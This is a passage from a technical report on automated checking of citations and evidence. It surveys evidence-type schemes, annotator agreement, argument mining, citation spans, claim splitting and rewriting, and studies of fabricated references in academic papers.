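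IBM's three types leave out much of what people offer to support their claims, and other researchers have used different categories for different kinds of text.

Park and Cardie (2014), in *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments*, studied public comments on two proposed sets of US rules, on airline passengers' rights and home mortgages. Hua and Wang (2017), in *Understanding and Detecting Supporting Arguments of Diverse Types*, used a debating website whose editors cite articles for their arguments, and labelled the sentences the editors had drawn on. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *AQE*, added evidence types to an existing collection of arguments from Wikipedia. Hansen and Hershcovich (2022), in *A Dataset of Sustainable Diet Arguments on Twitter*, kept IBM's three types and added two more for tweets.

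| Scheme | Material | Types | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinott and colleagues | Wikipedia | Study, expert, anecdotal | Finding evidence that a debater could quote |
| Park and Cardie | Comments on proposed regulations | Unverifiable, verifiable experiential, verifiable non-experiential | Deciding what support a statement ought to have |
| Hua and Wang | Articles cited in online debates | Study, factual, opinion, reasoning | Separating reported events from reported views |
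| Guo and colleagues | Wikipedia | Case, expert, research, explanation, others | Labelling all the evidence in a text, including the writer's own reasons |
| Hansen and Hershcovich | Tweets | Study, expert, anecdotal, fact, normative | Informal text, where people state facts without sources and appeal to values |

Unlike the other schemes, Park and Cardie's classifies statements by the support they need. Unverifiable statements, such as value judgements and most predictions, need a reason. Verifiable statements need objective evidence, except that evidence is optional for statements about the writer's own experience, because the writer may have none to offer. For example, a passenger who saw a flight attendant shout at people probably has no recording of it.

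This could be very useful to a checker because it would expose factual claims backed only by someone's reasoning. But the program was worst at identifying the type of statement that most needs evidence, verifiable statements that were not about personal experience. Its precision on these was 0.50 and its recall 0.55, so half its flags were wrong and it missed nearly half of these statements. Its F1 for unverifiable statements was 0.85, partly because they made up 70 per cent of the argumentative material and often contained "should".

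The "explanation" type in AQE covers reasons, consequences and elaborations of the claim. It makes up half of the evidence in that dataset, but IBM's scheme has no label for it. A report that listed only studies, experts and anecdotes would leave out most of the argument in many documents.

Hansen and Hershcovich's label "fact" is misleading because it covers information presented as known, with no clear source, whether or not it is true. "Normative" evidence describes a belief or value that the author holds. Their example is that it is morally wrong to cause animals pain for food.

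### Labels for the Rivertown paragraph

In the Rivertown paragraph, the recommendation that every town should offer breakfasts is the claim, so, under the published definitions, only Park and Cardie's scheme has a label for it, which is "unverifiable."

| Scheme | The 2021 study | Dr Ortiz | The mother | Two hundred towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinott and colleagues | Study | Expert | Anecdotal | Study or none |
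| Park and Cardie | Verifiable non-experiential | Verifiable non-experiential | Verifiable experiential | Verifiable non-experiential |
| Hua and Wang | Study | Opinion | Opinion or factual | Factual |
| Guo and colleagues | Research | Expert | Case | Research or others |
| Hansen and Hershcovich | Study | Expert | Anecdotal | Fact |

The study is easy to classify. Park and Cardie would call Dr Ortiz's remark verifiable, even though it looks like an opinion, because anyone with a recording could check that she said it. They treat a sentence about a governor who said that he enjoyed something in the same way. Confirming that Dr Ortiz made the remark would not show whether breakfast helps children concentrate, which is presumably what the reader cares about.

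Hua and Wang define opinion as a direct or indirect quotation from a person or group. An annotator who treats the mother's story as a quotation would therefore classify both her and the paediatrician as opinion, while one who treats it as a description of events would classify it as factual. The scheme does not separate experts from laypeople, which is probably the distinction a reader of the Rivertown paragraph would want most.

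### Rare types and disagreement between annotators

A classifier does badly when a type has few labelled examples or when the people who labelled them disagreed. Hua and Wang's data had both problems. Two annotators identified 995 supporting sentences and sorted them into the four types:

| Type | Sentences | Share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 95 | 9.6% | 0.61 |
| Factual | 497 | 49.9% | 0.75 |
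| Opinion | 363 | 36.5% | 0.71 |
| Reasoning | 40 | 4.0% | 0.29 |

If each annotator had labelled 40 of the 995 sentences as reasoning, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that they agreed on only about 13 of them. If each had labelled 95 as studies, a kappa of 0.61 would mean that they agreed on about 61. The annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence was reasoning or opinion, which is understandable because quoted people often give reasons. They discussed and resolved their disagreements afterwards, so the final labels should be more consistent than the initial ones. But if two experienced people who have read the same guidelines can't independently agree on which sentences belong to a type, there may be no consistent pattern for a program to learn.

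The rarity of reasoning sentences makes this worse. Hua and Wang trained their classifier on half the sentences and tested it on a quarter. If the types were spread evenly across these sets, the training set contained about 20 examples of reasoning and the test set about 10. One lucky guess would have raised the classifier's recall for reasoning by about 10 percentage points.

The classifier chose the right type 62 per cent of the time, but its F1 was only 0.436. F1 is lower because here it is an equally weighted average over the four types. A program that called every test sentence factual would have been right 52 per cent of the time, but its F1 would have been 0.68 for factual and 0 for the other three types, an average of 0.17. A classifier can therefore have respectable accuracy and still be nearly useless for studies and reasoning, so anyone choosing one should check its score on each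 type.

Guo and colleagues report that a simple classifier trained on their data reached an F1 of 0.90 for explanation, 0.78 for research, 0.74 for case, 0.70 for expert and 0.28 for "others". The scores don't depend only on the number of examples. Expert evidence was more common than research (18 per cent against 15) but harder to recognise, probably because an expert's reasoning reads much like anyone else's explanation. "Others" made up only 3 per cent of the data and, as a catch-all category, has no distinctive vocabulary.

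Annotators can agree well on evidence types under the right conditions. Guo and colleagues gave professional annotators detailed guidelines and showed them only sentences already accepted as evidence, and kappa was 0.864. Hansen and Hershcovich's crowd workers had to decide both whether a tweet was evidence for a topic and what type it was. Their kappa was 0.15, not far above chance, so a program's score against their labels would mean very little. Some of the difference in agreement may come from the text, since tweets are short and allusive.

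One remedy is to collect more labels for each sentence. The crowd workers who labelled sentences for Ein-Dor and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.47, even after the researchers had dropped the least reliable workers. But each final label was the majority vote of at least seven people, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Majority voting can't help when the guidelines are ambiguous, because the majority may then interpret them differently from one sentence to the next.

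### Evidence types and language models

In *AMELIA*, Savingy and Yun (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open general language model from Meta, on classifying evidence by type. They also tested DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that is much smaller than Llama. They combined three datasets, including one from IBM and the AQE data, and reduced the labels to five: study, expert, anecdotal, explanation and none.

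| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama with instructions only | 0.37 |
| Llama with instructions and one example of each type | 0.49 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.75 |

As with citation-need detection, fine-tuning beat prompting. The small fine-tuned model scored about 20 points higher than the much larger prompted one, though some of that advantage must come from learning the annotators' habits. The figures are a poor guide to what prompting can achieve now, because Llama 3.1 is old and weak by the standards of late 2026. A leading model with the full annotation guidelines in its prompt might do much better.

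Results are also likely to be worse in practice, because Savingy and Yun balanced their test so that every label was about equally common, while in real documents some labels are much more common than others. Suppose that a program recognises 75 per cent of each type and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four labels. On a balanced test, three-quarters of the sentences it labels "study" would be studies. On a collection like Hua and Wang's, with 95 studies among 995 sentences, it would correctly label 71 studies but also mislabel about 56 of the other 900 sentences as studies. The same program's precision for studies would therefore fall from 0.75 to 0.56.

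### Sentences that fit two types or none

Suppose the Rivertown writer had written, "Dr Ortiz says a 2021 study found that breakfasts cut absence." This is expert testimony about a study. Published examples label similar cases sometimes as expert evidence and sometimes as study evidence. Rinott and colleagues treat the cancer agency's classification of steroids as expert evidence, although such a body would base its view on research. Hua and Wang label a sentence that quotes a report from the IOM, an American medical institute, as study evidence. In IBM's results for study evidence, one correct answer is a passage in which a named man gives percentages for how much development aid succeeds.

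IBM's annotators could choose both types, which seems best for checking claims. The sentence about Dr Ortiz could be wrong because she never said it or because the study didn't find it, and with a single label, a checker would miss one of these possible errors.

The label for a statistic without a source, such as the two hundred towns, depends heavily on the scheme. Hua and Wang label a sentence "factual" when it reports that 1.4 million guns were stolen from American homes between 2005 and 2010. In Hansen and Hershcovich's scheme for Twitter, an unsourced figure for the tonnes of packaging that McDonald's produces is a "fact". But IBM's definition of a study includes numerical results, and someone must have counted the towns, so an annotator could reasonably choose "study". The unsourced number would then have the same label as published research. Hansen and Hershcovich's "fact" avoids this,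 and it may be the most useful label in any of the schemes for this report, because it marks evidence that itself needs a citation.

"Studies show that breakfast helps children learn" would probably count as study evidence, even though it names no study. When IBM's program looked for studies to support the claim that aid is ineffective, one correct answer was a sentence saying that "many econometric studies" had found no effect of aid on the speed of development. A sentence about a British parliamentary inquiry was wrong because it didn't report any findings, even though it named the inquiry and one of the researchers who gave evidence. Rinott and colleagues wanted passages that someone could use in a debate, where a finding is more useful than a reference. A person checking sources would prefer the sentence about the inquiry, because they could look the inquiry up. In Wikipedia, a footnote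 may identify the unnamed studies, but an essay without footnotes gives the reader no reference to follow. A program meant for checking should therefore record separately whether the text identifies the study.

Some anecdotes only illustrate a claim. If the Rivertown writer had reported a survey showing a fall in sleepiness across three schools and then added "One mother told us her son no longer falls asleep in class", the survey would support the claim and the story would illustrate it. AQE's "case" type includes examples, so the story would be a case either way. Rinott and colleagues require evidence to support the claim, but they accept that a story can do so through its emotional effect, even if nobody could infer the claim from it. A human reader can delete the story and check whether the claim loses any support. In the actual paragraph it would, because nothing else there concerns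 sleepiness. A program that labels every illustration as anecdotal evidence makes a well-researched article look as if it relies on stories.

Experts can also offer anecdotes. If Dr Ortiz described three patients who had become more attentive since they started eating breakfast, she would be a witness to those cases and an expert on what they mean. Rainer, Williams and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Retrieving and mining professional experience of software practice from grey literature*, when considering how to collect software developers' accounts of their work from blogs. They wanted to separate what a developer had seen from what the developer believed as a result, and expected this to be very hard in practice.

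### Why a study is not always the stronger evidence

The types can look like a ranking, with studies at the top and anecdotes at the bottom. Guo and colleagues write that the type "reflects how sufficiently the claims are supported". Hansen and Hershcovich call the normative and anecdotal evidence in their tweets weaker. *Prompt, Condition, and Generate* (Christensen, Yadav and Belongie, 2023) goes further. It looks for the unsupported claims behind online debates, and includes among them arguments that rest on anecdotal, expert or normative evidence instead of empirical studies. The cancer agency's view of steroids would fall into that group.

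The ranking has some basis. To find out whether breakfasts reduce absence across a town, someone needs to compare many children who get them with similar children who don't, which a study can do but one mother can't. If a checker knew only the types of two pieces of evidence for such a claim, it would be sensible to favor the study.

But a checker can usually find out more about the evidence, and its type may then stop mattering. The Rivertown study covered three schools and had no comparison group. The labels would be "study" and "expert" whether Dr Ortiz was summarising a dozen controlled trials or guessing. Her remark would be much better evidence about concentration than the study is about absence if she was summarising trials, and worse if she was guessing.

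Evidence of the same type can vary widely in quality. As evidence for making blood donation compulsory, Ein-Dor and colleagues accept a sentence about a study in which donors had an 88 per cent lower risk of heart attack and stroke. Blood services turn away many people who are ill, so donors would tend to be healthier even if giving blood did nothing for them. For the proposal to abandon Valentine's Day, they accept a survey in which 62 per cent of Canadians in relationships called it a waste of time and money. The survey is quantitative and may have been done well, but it measured opinions.

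The label "expert" is just as broad. Its definition requires known expertise on the topic, which a program that looks for a name followed by "believes" cannot check. Savingy and Yun also trained their model to detect fallacies, and one example is a reader's comment that all the experts agree about climate change, followed by a remark from Barack Obama. The correct label in that task is "appeal to authority", but an evidence-type classifier might well label the same comment "expert".

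The best type of evidence also depends on the claim. Rinott and colleagues' athlete claim is only that drugs *can* harm health, so one case would be enough if doctors could show that the drugs were the cause. For another claim, that performance-enhancing drugs are in line with the spirit of sport, they offer a philosopher's argument, and it is hard to imagine a study that would support it better. When a government agency wants to know what goes wrong for passengers on a delayed flight, passengers are the people to ask. Park and Cardie report that American agencies may use relevant and plausible personal accounts even without independent support. They add that an invented experience can be valuable to an agency if it is realistic. Such an account could help the agency foresee problems with a rule, but it would be alarming to find one cited as evidence in a document.

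Part of the confusion comes from mixing up supporting a claim with persuading people of it. Guo and colleagues defend their view of evidence types by saying that policymakers are more likely to adopt arguments backed by research. Hansen and Hershcovich instead concentrated on subjective and anecdotal evidence, citing research in which stories were better at changing people's opinions. Rainer and colleagues note that software developers trust their own and their colleagues' experience more than published research. All three may be right about their audiences, but they don't show which kind of evidence makes a claim more likely to be true.

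A type label also depends only on how the writer describes the evidence. The opening Rivertown sentence misreports its source but still counts as study evidence, and it would get the same label if the writer had made up the study. A document score that gave credit for each study, like those discussed in a later section, would therefore give credit for a made-up one.

Labelling the kind of evidence helps a checker decide what to check next. For a study, the checker should open the paper and look at the design, the sample and the stated conclusion. For an expert's statement, the checker should find out whether and where the expert said it, and whether their expertise covers the subject. An anecdote may be impossible to confirm, so it matters more whether the writer generalises from it. An unsourced fact needs a source before anyone can check it.

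## Matching claims to the evidence offered for them

Labels such as "study" or "expert" do not identify which claim the evidence is meant to support, and neither does anything else in the wording of the Rivertown paragraph. When the evidence is outside the document, a citation marker links it to the text, but the checker still has to work out how much of the text the writer meant the source to cover.

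### Support and attack between sentences

Argument-mining programs usually take statements in pairs and classify whether the first supports the second, attacks it or has no direct relation to it. Order matters, so five sentences make 20 pairs. In the Rivertown paragraph, probably only four of these pairs are linked, one from each of the other sentences to the recommendation.

For *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) collected 402 essays from an online forum where students ask for feedback. Annotators marked the claims and premises in each essay, then linked every premise to one claim or to another premise. In a sample essay, the writer claims that cloning will help people who need organ transplants, and supports this with the premise that cloned organs will match the patient's tissue. The writer supports that premise with another, that the organs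 can come from the patient's own stem cells. The writer later concedes that armies could misuse cloning, but counters that this is very unlikely.

Three annotators independently labelled 80 of the essays, with a kappa of 0.71 for support and 0.74 for attack. They hardly ever confused support with attack. But when one annotator marked a support link, another marked no link 39 per cent of the time, often because the two had chosen different targets for the same premise. For example, the mother's story in the Rivertown paragraph could support either the recommendation directly or Dr Ortiz's remark about concentration, and it is hard to tell which. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with younger writers. On a scale much like kappa, agreement was 0.81 on the components of the arguments and 0.58 on the relations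 between them.

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models on Stab and Gurevych's test essays. They gave each model a whole paragraph with two statements marked, and it labelled the relation between them "support", "attack" or "none". Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average F1 of 0.55 over the three labels, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.58. They also had two copies of Flash argue for the two likeliest labels while Pro judged the debate. Debating every pair gave 0.56, worse than Pro alone. Debating only the pairs on which Flash had low confidence gave 0.585, the best result. However, they chose the confidence cut-off by comparing six settings on the same test pairs, so the tiny lead over Pro may be luck.

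A fine-tuned relative of BERT averaged only 0.52, mainly because it recognised hardly any attacks, of which the test contains just 42. It nearly matched the best system on support links (0.61 against 0.63) and beat it on unrelated pairs (0.79 against 0.70). The prompted models probably predict links where the annotators marked none. Fine-tuning may also help less on unfamiliar text. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) reports that, on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, large reasoning models with no extra training did better than smaller fine-tuned ones.

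Baba and Chudziak gave the models statements that annotators had already marked. A program given an unannotated document must first find the statements itself, and *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) identifies this step as the main bottleneck in its system.

Labelling pairs also misses objections to the link between two statements. Savingy and Yun reproduce a short text in which the writer admits that sorting rubbish is annoying, adds that Germany produces far too much of it, and concludes that Berliners should lead the way in sorting. The amount of rubbish makes annoyance a poorer reason to refuse, even though sorting is still just as annoying, so the annotators drew an arrow from the statement about the amount to the *link* between two others. Similarly, given the caveat in the Rivertown study, the 12 per cent figure still stands but the recommendation no longer follows from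 it.

### Linking claims to evidence across a scientific paper

In a scientific paper, a claim in the introduction may depend on a result hundreds of sentences later. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIM-BENCH, a test of matching claims to evidence across a whole paper. Four doctoral students marked the claims in 100 recent papers on artificial intelligence and linked each one to its evidence in the methods, results or discussion. Other annotators repeated the work on 30 of the papers. Scoring one person's links against another's gave an F1 of only 0.62. Kappa was 0.66 for claims but 0.30 for evidence, partly because a claim often has several good pieces of evidence and people picked different ones.

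They prompted six models in three ways: to do everything in one pass, to find all the claims and then all the evidence, or to search the paper again for each claim. The best F1 was 0.59 for finding claims (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.47 for finding evidence (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4 Turbo found 69 per cent of the evidence the annotators had marked, but about two-thirds of what it returned did not match theirs. Searching claim by claim found the most evidence but also produced the most doubtful links. Claude produced 639 pairs this way and Llama 659, and both tended to link passages much farther apart than the annotators did.

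All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would surely do better. It is hard to say how much better, because a model loses marks for choosing sound evidence that the annotators did not select.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, early 2026) took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers and had programs rank passages, tables and figures from the rest of the same paper. Eight language models produced the answer key by majority vote, and a manual check of 100 items found more than 91 per cent of them correct. After fine-tuning, the best program had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.83, so its first or second suggestion was usually relevant. Its top 20 suggestions contained only 48 per cent of the relevant material, but the answer key seems to list more than 20 relevant items for many claims, so 20 suggestions couldn't have covered them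 all. One good passage may be enough for a person who wants to see whether a claim has any backing, but not for judging whether the claim is too strong, since the passage that limits it could be further down the list.

In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) used 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences to test whether models could start from a finding in the abstract, locate the matching hypothesis in the body, and then find the statistical result that tested it. Four fairly small models were better at finding hypotheses when they saw five well-chosen paragraphs instead of the whole paper (an average F1 of 0.50 against 0.39). Statistical results were much harder to find. The best method averaged 0.29, and the models scored only 0.47 to 0.55 even when the researchers gave them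 the correct paragraph.

In one of their examples, the program found the right study but returned the wrong result. The annotated result was that people describing outsiders mentioned *basic* mental states less often than people describing their own group, 9.7 per cent against 27.6. The program returned the result for *complex* mental states, 0.5 per cent against 3.6. Both results use the same statistical test and show a difference in the same direction, so a reader who glanced at the program's answer would probably accept it.

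### How far a citation reaches

Fetahu, Markert and Anand (2017), in *Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia*, call the text a citation covers its **citation span**. One of their examples is a sentence about Barack Obama with separate markers after his date of birth, the hospital where he was born and the remark that he is the first president from Hawaii. Each marker covers only part of the sentence. In other cases, one marker at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph.

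Programs use several rules to decide what a marker covers. Suppose the Rivertown article continues with this invented passage, in which [2] is the minutes of a council meeting and [1] is the study of three pilot schools:

> Dr Ortiz proposed free breakfasts in 2018. The council agreed to fund them the following year [2], and absence then fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools [1].

| Rule | Claim to check against [2] | Claim to check against [1] |
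|---|---|---|
| The sentence holding the marker | The council agreed to fund them the following year, and absence then fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools | The same sentence |
| The text back to the previous marker | Dr Ortiz proposed free breakfasts in 2018. The council agreed to fund them the following year | and absence then fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools |
| The paragraph | The whole passage | The whole passage |
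| Extraction by a language model | Rivertown's council agreed in 2019 to fund free school breakfasts | Absence fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools in Rivertown |

The sentence rule causes two false alarms here, because the minutes can't include a fall in absence that came later, and there is no reason to expect the council's vote in the study. The paragraph rule adds Dr Ortiz's proposal to both claims. Going back to the previous marker matches the study with only the fall in absence, but it also means checking the proposal against the minutes, and the writer may not have meant to cite a source for the proposal.

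The language model's versions (also invented) are the easiest to check, but the one for [1] omits the word "then", and with it the most doubtful part of the passage, the suggestion that the funding caused the fall. The results also depend on the instructions given to the model. The extraction prompt in *ResearcherBench* (2025) assigns a source to a claim only if the citation marker directly follows the claim, so Dr Ortiz's proposal would count as uncited.

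Fetahu and colleagues compared some of these rules on 509 Wikipedia citations. They split each paragraph into fragments at commas and other punctuation, read the cited source and marked the fragments it covered. About 63 per cent of the citations covered between half a sentence and one sentence, 9 per cent covered less and 28 per cent covered more. They also trained a model to label each fragment as covered or not, using clues such as its distance from the citation marker, changes of date and words shared with the source.

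| Rule | F1, all citations | Extra words | F1, half a sentence or less | F1, more than two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence holding the marker | 0.82 | 35% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Text back to the previous marker | 0.77 | 113% | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Trained model | 0.75 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.70 |

"Extra words" are the words a rule wrongly included, as a percentage of the true span. In this test the previous-marker rule took whole sentences, which explains some of its extra words. The trained model looks best on short spans, but Fetahu and colleagues retrained it for each span length, and in practice nobody knows the length in advance. Taking the whole sentence was the best single rule overall.

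These labels pose a problem for checking support because the annotators read the source to decide what a citation covered, and left out any fragment that the source didn't back. That makes sense for finding text that still needs a citation, but a support checker trained on these spans would learn to leave out the statements it should flag. It has to identify what the writer meant the source to cover, which can't be determined from the source. A version of the model without access to the source did almost as well, which is encouraging, although it was trained on the same labels.

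Both simple rules for deciding how much text a citation covers are in use on Wikipedia. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a discussion on the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, a Wikimedia researcher assumes that a citation covers the whole sentence, while a volunteer's checking tool takes the text back to the previous citation marker. The researcher does not think either rule is clearly better. Neither would work for the German Wikipedia article on Augsburg, where one citation seems to cover six paragraphs.

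### Making a claim self-contained

The phrase "and absence then fell by 12 per cent in three pilot schools" doesn't name a town or a year. If the source described several pilots, a checker couldn't tell which one to look at. To make a claim self-contained, a person or a language model replaces pronouns with names and relative dates with actual ones, and restores the subject and any conditions from the surrounding text. "The council agreed to fund them the following year" becomes "Rivertown's council agreed in 2019 to fund free school breakfasts". *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for answering questions about research papers, does this while extracting claims. Its prompt specifies that claims should make sense with little or no surrounding text.

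The source must also support each restored detail. Researchers often don't name the places they study, so source [1] might refer only to three schools in a market town. It would then support the bare phrase but not the version with "Rivertown". The year of the council's vote might appear only in the date at the top of the minutes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, checking a claim sometimes depends on such details outside the body of the source.

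Too little context makes a claim unclear, and too much makes the checker test several claims at once. The Wikimedia researcher suggested sending the checker the claim and its paragraph separately, with instructions to use the paragraph only to work out what the claim means. The researcher had noticed that the volunteer's tool saved each paragraph but apparently didn't pass it to the model. The suggestion seems worth trying, although a model might still check other statements in the paragraph.

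### Splitting a claim into components

Even a single sentence usually contains several claims. The Wikimedia researcher's example, slightly reworded, is that Soundgarden became one of the first grunge bands on a major label by signing to A&M Records in 1989. The researcher split it into four components:

- Soundgarden signed with A&M Records.
- It did so in 1989.
- A&M Records is a major label.
- Soundgarden is a grunge band and was one of the first to sign to a major label in 1989.

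The researcher expected most people to count three to five components. The last component could easily be split in two, and the second can't be true unless the first is. The first fifty claims the researcher examined, all added by people with fewer than ten edits, averaged 4.5 components. Some had more than ten because they listed a person's awards or roles. A source can therefore back part of a sentence in many ways, and a later section covers the verdict in such cases.

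Researchers have not agreed on when to stop splitting claims. The *PaperTrail* prompt calls for claims that cannot be divided further. *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, splits a statement only where its parts need different evidence, and its model is instructed to keep any conditions that limit the claim. Under that rule the signing and its date would probably stay together, since any source for one is likely to give the other. This rule seems closer to how people check claims.

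Splitting a claim into components can also lose part of its meaning. For example, "The council funded breakfasts, and absence then fell" might become "the council funded breakfasts" and "absence fell". A source could support both components while contradicting any connection between them, so the connection has to be a component too.

Finer splitting also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it is right about 95 per cent of components and its errors are independent, it would clear a fully supported claim with four components only 81 per cent of the time. Some components would also be details that no editor cares about. In a small test described by the Wikimedia researcher, an open model from OpenAI rated one claim as less than fully supported, apparently because the source didn't confirm that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. The researcher thinks that many editors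 would accept a source for the Soundgarden sentence if it confirmed the 1989 contract and gave some sign that the contract was unusual, and would rely on other sources to establish that the band played grunge. A program that gave all four components equal weight might report that the source backs very little of the sentence.

### When several sources support one claim

Suppose the Soundgarden sentence ends with two adjacent markers. One source is a news report of the contract, and the other is a history of grunge that puts the band among the first on a major label but gives no date. A program that tests the sentence against each source separately will conclude that neither supports it, even though together they support all of it. Treating the text since the previous marker as the claim works even less well, because there is no text between the two markers and the second source is left with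 no claim to support. A volunteer developer writing in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* reports that the existing tools cannot handle several references that back different parts of a claim.

When a claim cites a group of sources, splitting it into components helps because the program can check each component against every source and accept it if any of them backs it. The program should also record which source backed each component, since an irrelevant citation could otherwise go unnoticed beside a good one.

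This still fails if a component depends on combining two sources. Suppose one source gives the date of Soundgarden's contract and another gives the date of a rival band's, but neither states that Soundgarden signed first. A reader could infer this from the dates and would be right to accept it in an essay, but on Wikipedia the claim might break the rule against combining sources to reach a new conclusion.

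Argument mining has the same difficulty. In the cloning essay, one premise is that organ donors are rare and another is that cloning would shorten the wait for an organ. Together they make a stronger case than either does alone, but the annotation links each premise to its target separately. Stab and Gurevych left the grouping of premises for later analysis. Guo and colleagues' Wikipedia data has 3,407 claims and 8,319 pieces of evidence, or about 2.4 per claim, so the problem could come up often.

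### Rewriting the claim before checking it

*Understanding before verifying* (August 2026) combines several of these steps in a procedure called **claim normalization**. A language model, GPT-5 mini, rewrites the citing sentence in three stages before another program evaluates it. An invented example of a citing sentence is "Attendance worries every council, but Ortiz (2021) found that absence fell by 12 per cent in three schools, where pupils also liked the food [1], and other towns could copy the scheme."

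1. The model keeps only the part that the marker is there to support, which removes the opening remark and the suggestion about other towns.
2. It makes the cited study the subject, so "Ortiz (2021) found" becomes "The study found". The researchers had noticed that models sometimes failed to realise that an author's name and a year referred to the paper in front of them.
3. It puts everything that remains into one sentence joined by "and": "The study found that absence fell by 12 per cent in three schools and that pupils liked the food."

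The last stage does the opposite of splitting. It makes the components easy to see but leaves them in one claim with one verdict.

The researchers tested the procedure on citations in library and information science. Three experts had labelled 1,444 of them as accurate, a minor error or a major error, and 144 of these served as the test set. The average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for nine fine-tuned classifiers and from 0.47 to 0.56 for nine prompted language models. The paper describes these gains as 12 and 10 per cent, but they are percentage points, so the relative improvement is larger. The comparison uses each model's best-scoring setting on the same 144 citations, which probably inflates the results slightly.

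Most of the gain came from finding better evidence. GPT-5 mini found 50 per cent of the evidence the experts had selected when it searched the cited paper using the original sentence, and 64 per cent when it used the rewritten one. Using the rewritten sentence for the final judgement helped the fine-tuned classifiers slightly but made no clear difference to the language models, perhaps because they can already understand convoluted sentences. The Wikimedia researcher similarly concluded that there was no need to split claims beforehand when a language model was the judge.

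Human rewriting still worked better than rewriting by GPT-5 mini. Across evidence types, the fine-tuned classifiers averaged 0.45 with the original sentences, 0.47 with GPT-5 mini's rewrites and 0.50 with human rewrites. The researchers tested only one rewriting model and one academic field, so the gains might differ with other models or fields.

The first stage carries a risk that these scores don't measure directly. The model has to remove the citing author's own additions, including generalisations, without having seen the source. If a writer cites a study of three schools for a claim about schools everywhere, the generalisation is the error. A model that treated it as the writer's own comment would delete it and pass on a claim that the source fully supports. Keeping the original sentence beside the rewritten one would at least let a human reviewer see what the model removed.

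## Obtaining the source and finding the relevant passage

Once a checker has worked out which claim a citation belongs to, it has to confirm that the cited work exists, get a copy, extract the text and find the passage that bears on the claim. A failure at any of these steps can make a sound citation look bad.

### Confirming that the source exists

Writers who ask a language model for references sometimes receive and publish references to works that don't exist. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) looked for such references in the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, comparing 2021, before ChatGPT's release, with 2025. Their program splits each paper's bibliography into entries and looks them up in six online catalogues. It accepts only exact title matches, which leaves about 5 to 10 references per paper for a person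 to check. That person searches the web and, if that fails, looks up the cited pages in the cited volume.

The 2021 proceedings contained no untraceable references, while the 2025 proceedings contained 38, in 13 of 353 papers. The share of 2025 papers with at least one ranged from under 2 per cent to nearly 6 per cent, depending on the conference.

The 6 per cent is a rough figure. The 38 include references with a rephrased title, but a reader could still find the source because a similar paper by the listed authors appears at the cited location. The proceedings were also small, from under 50 papers to over 100, so a few papers can change each percentage considerably. The count could also be too low because it leaves out websites, since nobody can prove that a missing page never existed.

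Other fields have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that 76.7 per cent of the reviewers they surveyed do not check references thoroughly, which helps explain why peer review often misses non-existent ones.

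### What a database lookup can show

A work missing from the databases may still be real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references. The first search failed for 4.9 per cent of them, often because the source was not an academic work or the program had misread the title. After a language model cleaned up the entries and the program searched again, 1.54 per cent still had no match.

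The researchers therefore treated the rate of unmatched references from before language models as the normal level of error and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 this excess was 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91 per cent in SSRN, which hosts preprints in law and the social sciences. The method works for a whole literature but can't identify which individual references are fake.

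Someone has to check a suspect reference by hand to confirm that it is fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references as fabricated through manual checks. One of the 30 had a real title and the correct venue but every author was wrong, so a lookup by title alone would have missed it.

The two largest counts of fabricated references are far apart. An audit in *The Lancet* flagged 4,046 among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for the same archive in August 2025 alone. According to Practical Neurology, the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of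 its own, so this exclusion may explain much of the gap. The audit also estimated its precision but not its recall.

Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told 林姿辰, a reporter for a Chinese business newspaper, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. At the audit's scale, wrongly flagging one reference in a thousand would produce about 97,000 false alarms. Both studies nevertheless found a steep rise in fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the audit's rate for 2023 as one paper in 2,828.

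A match in a database can mislead too. Once a paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may give that work its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their own procedure accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it, so it would accept an invented title that several authors had copied. Bienz and colleagues found one otherwise untraceable title on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. The document had empty figures and was uploaded on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. A web search would confirm that this document exists, even though it provides almost no evidence for any claim.

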